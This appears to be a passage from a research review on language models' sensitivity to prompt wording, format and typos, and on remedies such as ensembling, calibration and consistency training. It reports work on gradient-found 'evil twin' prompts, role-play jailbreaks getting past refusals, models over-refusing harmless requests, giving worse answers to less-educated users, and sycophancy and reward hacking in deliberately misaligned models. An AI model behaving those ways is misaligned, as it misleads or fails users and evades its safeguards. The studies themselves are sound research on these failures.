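Computer code provides fairly direct evidence that models make this kind of inference. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave Codex, an early model for writing programs, prompts with subtle bugs such as a single mistyped character. Codex wrote buggier code after these prompts than after clean ones, even though the researchers instructed it to write correct code. They thought unfamiliar input was unlikely to explain much of this effect, because the training data contained plenty of code with such bugs.

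*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size, although larger models wrote more correct code overall. We should expect this if better predictors make better use of evidence about the author. The results support that mechanism, but they do not show that a harmless typo has the same effect, because a bug changes what a program does.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) extends the idea to factual questions. It proposes that a model infers from the context whether a truthful or untruthful author is writing, and continues accordingly. In support, the researchers trained probes on a model's hidden states for a question, and these could predict whether the answer would be truthful before the model had written any of it. But such a probe might only detect questions that the model tends to get wrong, regardless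 of who seems to be asking.

### Likely words and unlikely words

A rare form can also cause errors because the model has had little practice with it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known source for the claim that models are sensitive to how probable a text is, even when probability has nothing to do with the task. The title refers to the traces that autoregression, or next-word prediction, leaves in other tasks. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places.

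Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The most likely output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

In a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message, so how common a sentence is should not matter. But a model estimates fit imperfectly. If the correct sentence seems to fit three times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as common, the model gives the wrong one more than three times the probability of the correct one.

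GPT-4 decoded 51% of coded messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when the result was a jumble.

These large effects concern the probability of the answer, whereas most surface changes alter the prompt. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the probability of the input would matter less, and their results agree. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in the same cipher, 10% of less likely ones and 11% of scrambled ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 when it reversed words, translated into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In counting tasks the effects were mostly tiny, and two of the four were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only recall of birthdays showed a large effect, with 99% correct for the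 most frequently mentioned people and 23% for the least, but replacing one person's name with another's is not a surface change.

Two smaller experiments come closer to the edits in this report. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). Only the result for alternating capitals differed significantly from the others. Alternating capitals also break words into unusual tokens, so the lower score could come from the rarity of the text, the unusual tokens or both. In the other experiment, both models calculated better when the prompt began with a sentence that added no information, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input".

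*Embers of Autoregression* is therefore good evidence that models drift towards probable answers, and much weaker evidence that an improbable prompt harms them.

### What later tests added

Reasoning reduces a model's bias toward probable answers but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

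o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task. A model can apparently compensate for a task's unfamiliarity by reasoning longer, so accuracy alone may not show the difference.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) test the effect of the prompt's own wording most directly, in *Adam's Law*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of a set of school mathematics problems from GSM8K ten times in more common words and ten times in rarer ones, and scored every version by the geometric mean of its word frequencies. They kept the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of a problem only if three annotators all agreed that both meant the same as the original, which left 738 pairs. The more common wording raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7%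 to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

A gain of eight points on three models is hard to attribute to chance, but there are reasons for caution. The scores are oddly low, since DeepSeek-V3 did worse with rare words than the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B did in the rounding tests on a sample from the same benchmark. The prompt or the marking may have lowered the scores. Lu and colleagues also report that a model which solved the rare version always solved the common one too, which is surprising given how often answers change by chance. The study didn't test people on the problems, so we don't know how much the rare words would have slowed or misled a human reader.

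*FreqBLiMP* (2026) confirms one step in the explanation by showing that every base model it tested assigned lower probability to grammatical sentences when they contained rarer words. This held even though the paper took word frequencies from an outside collection of texts rather than the models' own training data.

### Why instruction tuning helps only partly

McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning aside because next-word prediction takes up much more of the training. But instruction tuning probably weakens the model's inference from a text's form to its author. An instruction-tuned model treats its reply as a separate turn, so a typo in the request is poor evidence about the quality of the reply.

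In the worked example, the effect could shrink without disappearing. If training had taught the model that only 1% of replies come from careless authors, instead of 20%, the same typo would raise the expected error rate from 10.2% to 11.8%, a change of less than two points instead of ten. The effect would vanish only if the model assigned zero probability to careless replies or treated the typo as irrelevant to the reply. Even then, instruction tuning alone wouldn't give the model the practice it lacks with rare words and formats.

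A text's surface form could also change a model's answer by suggesting who the user is, because a helpful assistant is supposed to adapt to the person it is talking to. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested whether answers depend on the user by giving GPT-4, Llama 3 and a Claude model a short biography of the user. All three were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker. The drop was largest when both were true. However, the biographies stated the user's background explicitly, and a typo or a clumsy sentence is much weaker evidence of it.

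Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) offers a similar account of current assistants. In this account, the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic leaves open whether the account will keep working, because models might become less like simulated characters as later training gets longer and more intensive. Such training already grew substantially in 2025. The form-as-evidence argument is uncertain for the same reason, since most of its direct support comes from models released between 2021 and 2024.

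### Prompts that only a model would confuse

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat texts as alike that no person would. *Prompts have evil twins* describes a way to find such texts. The researchers took an ordinary prompt $p^*$, had the small chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to it, and searched for another prompt $p$ that made the same replies as likely as possible. They measured the distance between the two prompts with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

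$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\bigr]$$

where $r$ is a reply sampled after $p^*$. The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt behind the 100 replies. An algorithm then used gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens and swapped them in one at a time. The result was usually gibberish. For "Describe the star formation process", one version of the twin reads "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect".

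| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Distance of the guess | Distance of the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |

The twin was closer than GPT-4's guess for 92 of 100 prompts. Many twins also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4 rated the replies on a three-point scale and gave the top mark to Gemini Pro's replies for 75 of the 100 twins, to its own for 62 and to Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

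A distance of 4.4 is small but not negligible. A typical reply is about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that is a difference of only about 4.5% per token, compared with about 18% for GPT-4's guess.

The guesses also do worse in this comparison than a fair paraphrase would. GPT-4 never saw the original prompts, and its guess about soil does not specify a number of methods, so some of the distance reflects a real difference in meaning. The search, by contrast, directly optimised the distance that the researchers later measured.

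### What makes the gibberish work

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed such prompts in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They searched for ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B, a base model, continue exactly as it had after a Wikipedia passage, and ended up with 208. They repeated the main experiments on five other small models with similar results.

About 73% of the strings still produced the same continuation after the researchers deleted at least one token. Those strings lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average, so part of the text that made them look so strange had no effect on the continuation. The last token could almost never be deleted or replaced without changing the continuation, and it usually joined naturally with the words that followed. For example, one string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies", ended with "they", and led to "attack the body's own tissues".

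The remaining tokens ranged from keywords to fillers. A keyword could be exchanged only for a few related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", while hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace a filler. Half of all tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was 303.

The four researchers also marked the tokens that looked important to them, and their choices matched the measurements fairly well. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. The researchers had seen the continuation first, which makes the task much easier, but the strings are still less opaque than they seem.

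Rakotonirina and colleagues' strings meet an easier standard than the evil twins. Each string reproduces a single continuation, averaging about eight tokens, while the evil-twin method compares the probabilities of many replies. Two prompts can share their most likely continuation and differ in all the others, so these strings needn't mean the same to the model in the continuation-based sense.

Some of the deletions had similar effects on ordinary Wikipedia text, where the dispensable tokens were typically words such as "the", "of" and "a". Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the gibberish works because of how models process language in general. Much of a short continuation depends on a few content words and the final token.

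### When "not" and word order get lost

A model that relies on keywords should sometimes miss small words and changes in word order that reverse a meaning. *Prompts have evil twins* cites several cases. Jang and colleagues (2023) found that models did poorly on negated requests, such as one for an incorrect example. Webson and Pavlick (2022) replaced the instructions in prompts with irrelevant text, often without any loss of accuracy. Min and colleagues (2022) gave the solved examples in a prompt random labels, so that a positive film review might be labeled negative, and accuracy hardly fell. The models in these studies are several generations old, so the results don't show how often current models overlook a "not".

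*Embers of Autoregression* reports a clear failure with word order. GPT-4 was asked to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it and leave everything else alone. It succeeded 83% of the time when the correct answer was a normal sentence, but 2% of the time when it was a jumble. In one case, the sentence should have ended "he takes more in", but GPT-4 wrote the more likely "he takes in more". It may have read the order correctly and failed only to reproduce it, but a user who needs an exact copy still gets the wrong text.

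The training goal explains this insensitivity as well. Ignoring a word makes a model's predictions less accurate only when that word changes what comes next. Most replies about soil use the same vocabulary whether the question asks for two methods or three, so a number that matters a great deal to the person asking may have little effect on the average prediction. Conversely, a typo can be irrelevant to the person but help the model predict the text that follows.

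### Giving people the altered instructions

Calling a model too sensitive assumes that people would be steadier. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this assumption in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They gave people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version per task. Every model labelled each text 100 times.

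They compared the distributions of labels with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the offensiveness task, the table gives the divergence between the labels produced under the altered and original instructions. The last column shows whether a statistical test found a significant change in people's labels.

| Change to the instructions | Range over five models | People | Significant for people |
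|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order of labels | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | yes |
| Different conjunction | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | no |
| Typo in a label | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | no |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | no |
| Labels of different intensity | 0.19–0.45 | 0.33 | yes |
| Different number of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | yes |
| Added definitions | 0.16–0.33 | 0.33 | yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.19–0.43 | 0.33 | yes |
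| Request to take care | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 | no |

People seem less stable than the models for some edits, probably because most of the human distance is noise. Two groups of ten people will rarely split in exactly the same way, even with identical instructions. Changing a conjunction should hardly matter to anyone, yet it produced a human distance of 0.31. People's distances barely vary with the type of edit, whereas a model's may be near zero for one edit and large for another.

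Li and colleagues conclude that new labels change how both people and models answer, and that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger, since replacing the labels had the most significant effect on people in both tasks. Some of that effect is unavoidable, because a person given an extra category will sometimes use it.

The second half needs qualifying, because reversing the labels did significantly change people's offensiveness ratings, and a typo in a label changed their choice of emotions. Both results are uncertain, because the test treated all answers as independent although each person labelled about 20 texts. A few lenient raters in one group could shift the totals even if the instructions had no effect.

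*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gives people a clearer advantage. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, scored replies and summaries under five wordings of the same instructions. Ten annotators used the same wordings on 650 items, with at least three people per item. When a model received one wording repeatedly, it agreed with itself at 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the five wordings, agreement was 0.80 for people and fell to 0.24 for models according to the paper's text, although its detailed results by model and task average 0.40.

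The human figure includes disagreements between different people, which makes the models' inconsistency with themselves more striking. Two older annotation studies that Subasic and colleagues cite found that rewording the guidelines lowered human agreement by only about 0.09 and 0.11. However, the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they didn't rescale the models' figures the same way, the two aren't directly comparable, and the gap could be smaller.

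The models were also much more consistent on some tasks than on others. Their agreement averaged 0.69 when they checked whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, but 0.28 when they scored open-ended replies out of ten.

The five wordings weren't perfectly equivalent, since annotators rated their similarity at 76 out of 100. The criterion for a reply was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another, so a difficult but intelligible reply could pass the first and fail the second. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge such effects and suggest that models respond to hints in wording, which is useful in conversation but unwelcome when a model is used as a measuring instrument.

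Survey researchers have known for decades that people can answer equivalent questions differently, and that the order of the options can also change their answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compares these effects with the effects of wording on models. In its test, a model chose the more promising of two business plans. Restructuring the clauses of the question shifted the model's choices by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. The test used a single pair of plans and included no people, so the comparison with surveys is an analogy. Li and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who found that commercial models responded to changes in survey questions that hardly affected people.

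### When the difference is an error

As with tone, evidence about the author can't change a fixed answer. Worse arithmetic after unusual capitalization and worse answers for less educated users are therefore errors, even if the same inferences about the author would help the model predict how a text continues.

Other tasks require inference, so a different response can be correct. When Camuffo and colleagues asked the model to judge the two business plans as an investor and as an environmental activist, its choices shifted by 69 points. They count this as instability, but two people in those roles might well disagree. They also found that adding a famous backer's name shifted the choices by about 13 points more than adding an unknown name. They compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences the judgement of another. But the model was asked which plan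 was more likely to succeed, and a wealthy investor's support is relevant to that. The same shift would be an error if it had been asked which plan was better written.

A model's response can match people's and still be wrong. If reversing the labels makes both people and models rate the same joke as more offensive, both have made a mistake, and a model that faithfully copies human ratings will reproduce it. Matching people is a reasonable goal for simulating a survey, but not for getting a stable measurement.

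Even where form is legitimate evidence, an inference from it is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If careless typists were no more likely than others to get facts wrong, the typo in the worked example should not have changed the expected error rate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case where the assumptions failed. Six frontier models had to match three short texts to three real people of known age and gender. One of the young authors wrote formally, and most of the models attributed that text to the wrong person with high confidence. Three texts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that current models still treat formality as a sign of age and can give it too much weight.

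## Making a model ignore surface changes

A typo in a factual question shouldn't change the answer, so a developer may want a model that ignores it. Some remedies described so far suit only one kind of change. A list of digit equivalents helps with unfamiliar scripts, and the Korean typo detector determines when a model should reason before answering. Written reasoning recovered less than half a point of Claude's losses in Brittlebench. Qin and colleagues found more stable interactions in models that were larger, dense, instruction-tuned or given solved examples, but someone using a finished model can change only the examples. More general remedies adjust the model's output or train the model further.

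### Adjusting the output

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared four general remedies on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. The 52 tasks, which included logic problems and harassment detection, all had fixed answer options. For each task, the researchers used ten formats that differed in details such as capital letters, separators and option markers. They compared each remedy with an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples, and counted it as a success if it significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats across the tasks.

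One remedy, a template ensemble, runs the question $x$ in $N$ formats $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and chooses the option with the highest average probability:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

Averaging the probabilities across formats reduced the gap for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can pull the average toward the wrong answer. Suppose there are two options, and three formats give the correct one probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05. The average is 0.40, so the ensemble chooses the wrong option even though two of the three formats favoured the right one.

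A majority vote avoids this problem and also works for commercial models whose probabilities users can't see. On ten of the tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found that voting reduced the gap from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. Both models were already much steadier than Llama-3.1-8B, whose gap was 16.1 points, but their gaps still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Both kinds of ensemble need a separate run for every format, and they leave the model itself as sensitive as before.

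Batch calibration is cheaper. It corrects for a format's general preference for some options by subtracting each option's average log probability over a batch of $B$ questions:

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_y \Bigl[\log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log p(y \mid x_j)\Bigr]$$

For example, with one format a model might give "positive" an average log probability of −0.4 over a batch of film reviews and "negative" an average of −1.4. If one review scores −0.6 for "positive" and −0.9 for "negative", subtracting the averages gives −0.2 and +0.5, so the label changes to "negative". In the main test, this correction was the best remedy for sensitivity, significantly reducing the gap for six of the eight models and raising average accuracy for all eight.

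But batch calibration assumes that the options are about equally common. If 90% of the reviews really are positive, the model should predict "positive" more often, and subtracting the average removes useful information. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making one answer correct for 90% of the questions in each task. They ranked the four remedies and the ordinary prompt from 1 (best) to 5, using a measure of accuracy that accounts for unequal group sizes. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7. Pecher and colleagues also found that calibration added little once a prompt contained solved examples, so its advantage may be smaller in other settings.

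Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces random tokens in the prompt and penalises answers whose probability varies a lot as a result. It had the worst average rank with both balanced and unbalanced answers.

The effect of format also depended on how the answer was read. Across formats, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points when the model wrote its answer and 1.5 points when the software chose the most probable option. The software accepted a written answer only if it exactly matched the expected text after some tidying, so part of the difference may come from correct answers in an unexpected form. On longer mathematics answers, Seleznyov and colleagues found no method of choosing tokens that was steadier for every model.

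### Training on varied formats

*When Punctuation Matters* tested a fourth remedy, fine-tuning on copies of the same examples in different formats. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Fine-tuning raised accuracy far more than the other remedies did, but it significantly reduced the gap between formats for only one model. The gap did not change significantly for six models, and it grew for one.

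Much of the accuracy gain depended on training with similar tasks. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained the models on a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt. New combinations of familiar separators and capitals made little difference, but the training had hardly reduced sensitivity, so there was little benefit to lose.

Varied examples encourage consistency only indirectly, by teaching the same answer in each format. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) adds an explicit penalty for different outputs. Seleznyov and colleagues write the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

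$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y_1, y) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat y_2, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_1 \,\|\, \bar p_2)$$

The first two terms measure how badly the model predicts the correct answer $y$ from each version of the prompt. The third is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the two output distributions averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This penalty pushes the two distributions together even when both versions already lead to the same choice. For example, if one version gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.06.

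In the tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, adding this penalty produced larger gaps and lower accuracy than fine-tuning on varied formats alone. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) had more success with a related method that needs no correct answers. The method finds the model's most common answer across several versions of a prompt and trains the model towards it. Across 11 datasets, the model's answers became more consistent and more accurate, and the improvement carried over to formats left out of training.

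### Merging the lessons from different templates

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, investigated why training on many templates helps so little. In each training step, a gradient determines how much to raise or lower every parameter. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each template and found that, for 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least one template's gradient would raise the parameter while another's would lower it. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

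Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines them differently:

1. Calculate one gradient for each template from the same examples.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining values to find which direction has more total weight.
4. Average only the values that point in that direction.

Suppose four templates give one parameter the values +0.6, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, and none is small enough for Prompt-TIES to drop. Ordinary averaging gives +0.1. The positive values have a larger total magnitude than the negative ones, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive values and gets +0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the values at random instead of dropping the smallest ones.

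Sadrieh trained base versions of four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which covered kinds of task absent from training, such as choosing the more plausible ending to a story. All the templates were human-written and differed in wording and structure. The score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the expected text appears in the reply in the same order.

Sadrieh measured sensitivity as the average variance within a question, as in Brittlebench, but left out questions that the model failed with every template, because those would also count as perfectly stable.

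The table gives the average score out of 100, followed by the average variance. A good remedy has a high score and a low variance.

| Model | One template | Several templates | Consistency penalty | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.1 / 0.133 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 54.1 / 0.056 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.2 / 0.114 | 52.1 / 0.124 | 50.0 / 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 / 0.036 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 64.3 / 0.026 |
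| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 / 0.033 | 59.9 / 0.033 | 56.9 / 0.036 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

Compared with ordinary training on several templates, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 55% for Qwen3-0.6B and 41% for Llama-3.2-1B, but lowered their average scores by 0.7 and 2.2 points. It helped the two larger models much less, and Qwen3-8B lost almost 5 points with no gain in stability. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is the reason, because the parameters it adds may not line up well enough to merge one by one. Only the two larger models were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of model size.

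The large reductions also depend on how answers are scored. When Sadrieh scored the most probable option instead of the written answer, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen3-0.6B. So the method mostly made the small models' written answers more consistent, which is still a real improvement for people who read them, but it hardly changed how consistently the models ranked the options.

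The test used only new tasks and new templates, so the gain carried over to both. It is unknown whether the gain would extend to typos, because training and testing varied only wording and structure. Prompt-TIES also did not fix the low scores on the worst templates. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average score with the worst template for each dataset was 30.4 with Prompt-TIES, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on several templates. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score.

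For the same small Llama model, the consistency penalty's advantage over ordinary training on several templates didn't carry over to unseen tasks. On new examples of the training tasks, the divergence between templates was 0.024 with the penalty and 0.032 with ordinary training. On unseen tasks, it was 0.088 with the penalty and 0.084 with ordinary training. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the penalty gave the lowest variance of any method.

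### More templates, or more similar hidden states

Training on more templates seems to help more than finding a good one. Llama-3.2-1B's average score was 54.1 when it was trained on all available templates, up from 48.1 with only the first template for each dataset. Choosing a single template by its earlier results was unreliable, and the two small models agreed on the best one for only about 30% of the datasets.

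Recommendations differ on how to arrange the templates during training. Sadrieh recommends shuffling them, while Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, prefer to use one template in each small batch of examples. In their test, that arrangement raised Llama-3.2-1B's worst-template score from 21.0 to 36.3. The two studies used the same four models but different sets of training templates, and the best arrangement varied between models in both, so neither recommendation is firmly established.

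Sadrieh also tested whether making hidden states more similar makes answers more consistent. The CoIN method rewards the model when two versions of the same example have similar hidden states and different examples have dissimilar ones. It normally compares the states after the model has read the correct answer. Sadrieh moved the comparison to the end of the prompt, and a measure of how well the hidden states there separate versions of the same question from other questions rose from 0.21 to 0.61 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 for Qwen3-0.6B. Yet the answers were no more stable, and Qwen's score fell by 4.4 points. This is direct evidence that similar hidden states aren't enough to produce consistent answers, at least in these two small models.

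### What a model should not ignore

A model trained only with a consistency penalty could minimize it by giving the same reply to every prompt. Including correct answers in the training data prevents this, but it preserves only the distinctions that the data covers. Whoever chooses the pairs of "equivalent" prompts decides which differences the model should ignore.

Sadrieh manually removed templates that changed the task and applied the consistency penalty only to templates with the same expected answer. That rule is harder to apply to ordinary messages. Training on pairs that differ only in capital letters could teach a model to confuse mercury with Mercury, and swapping commas and points could teach it to misread German numbers. If training treats "I have a rash" and "Oh god, I've got a rash!" as equivalent, the model learns to ignore alarm that a doctor might want to ask about.

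An average score can hide this kind of damage. Suppose capitalization matters in 1% of questions. If ignoring it raises accuracy by 2 points on the other 99% and lowers it by 50 points on that 1%, overall accuracy still rises by about 1.5 points.

To detect the damage, a test needs some edits that should change the answer as well as some that should not. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) used both kinds and found that adding "not" to every line of a conversation hardly changed how the models represented it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes how making an image classifier resist small changes can also make it miss changes that matter.

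A model can ignore changes in wording and still notice changes in meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match captions to pictures. Several CLIP-family models gave paraphrased captions similar scores and still preferred the original caption to one with a changed meaning. The SigLIP models' scores varied more between paraphrases, and their preference for the original over a caption with a changed meaning was close to chance. The same design could test how language models handle changes to commas or capitals.

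Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, measured a related drawback in language models. They trained models to respond to a prompt with a misleading addition as they had responded to the prompt without it. The additions, which included a user's wrong opinion and role-play meant to get around a refusal, went well beyond surface changes. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to repeat its original replies cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. It answered 75.5% of these. A method that matched hidden states instead raised that to 88.3% but let far more harmful requests through.

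The harmless requests were unusually difficult cases, so the loss would probably be smaller in everyday use. Accuracy on MMLU did not fall after the same kind of training was used to make models resist wrong opinions, but MMLU questions seldom depend on the details that such training might teach a model to ignore. Irpan and colleagues warn that models could end up "ignoring too much information", and that their tests may have missed a loss of attention to detail.

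Consistency training can also reinforce bad behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. One method kept only replies that agreed across answer formats, such as plain text and JSON. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs. Most of these methods train a model on its own replies, so if it reliably agrees with a user's wrong answer, the training can teach it to do so more often.
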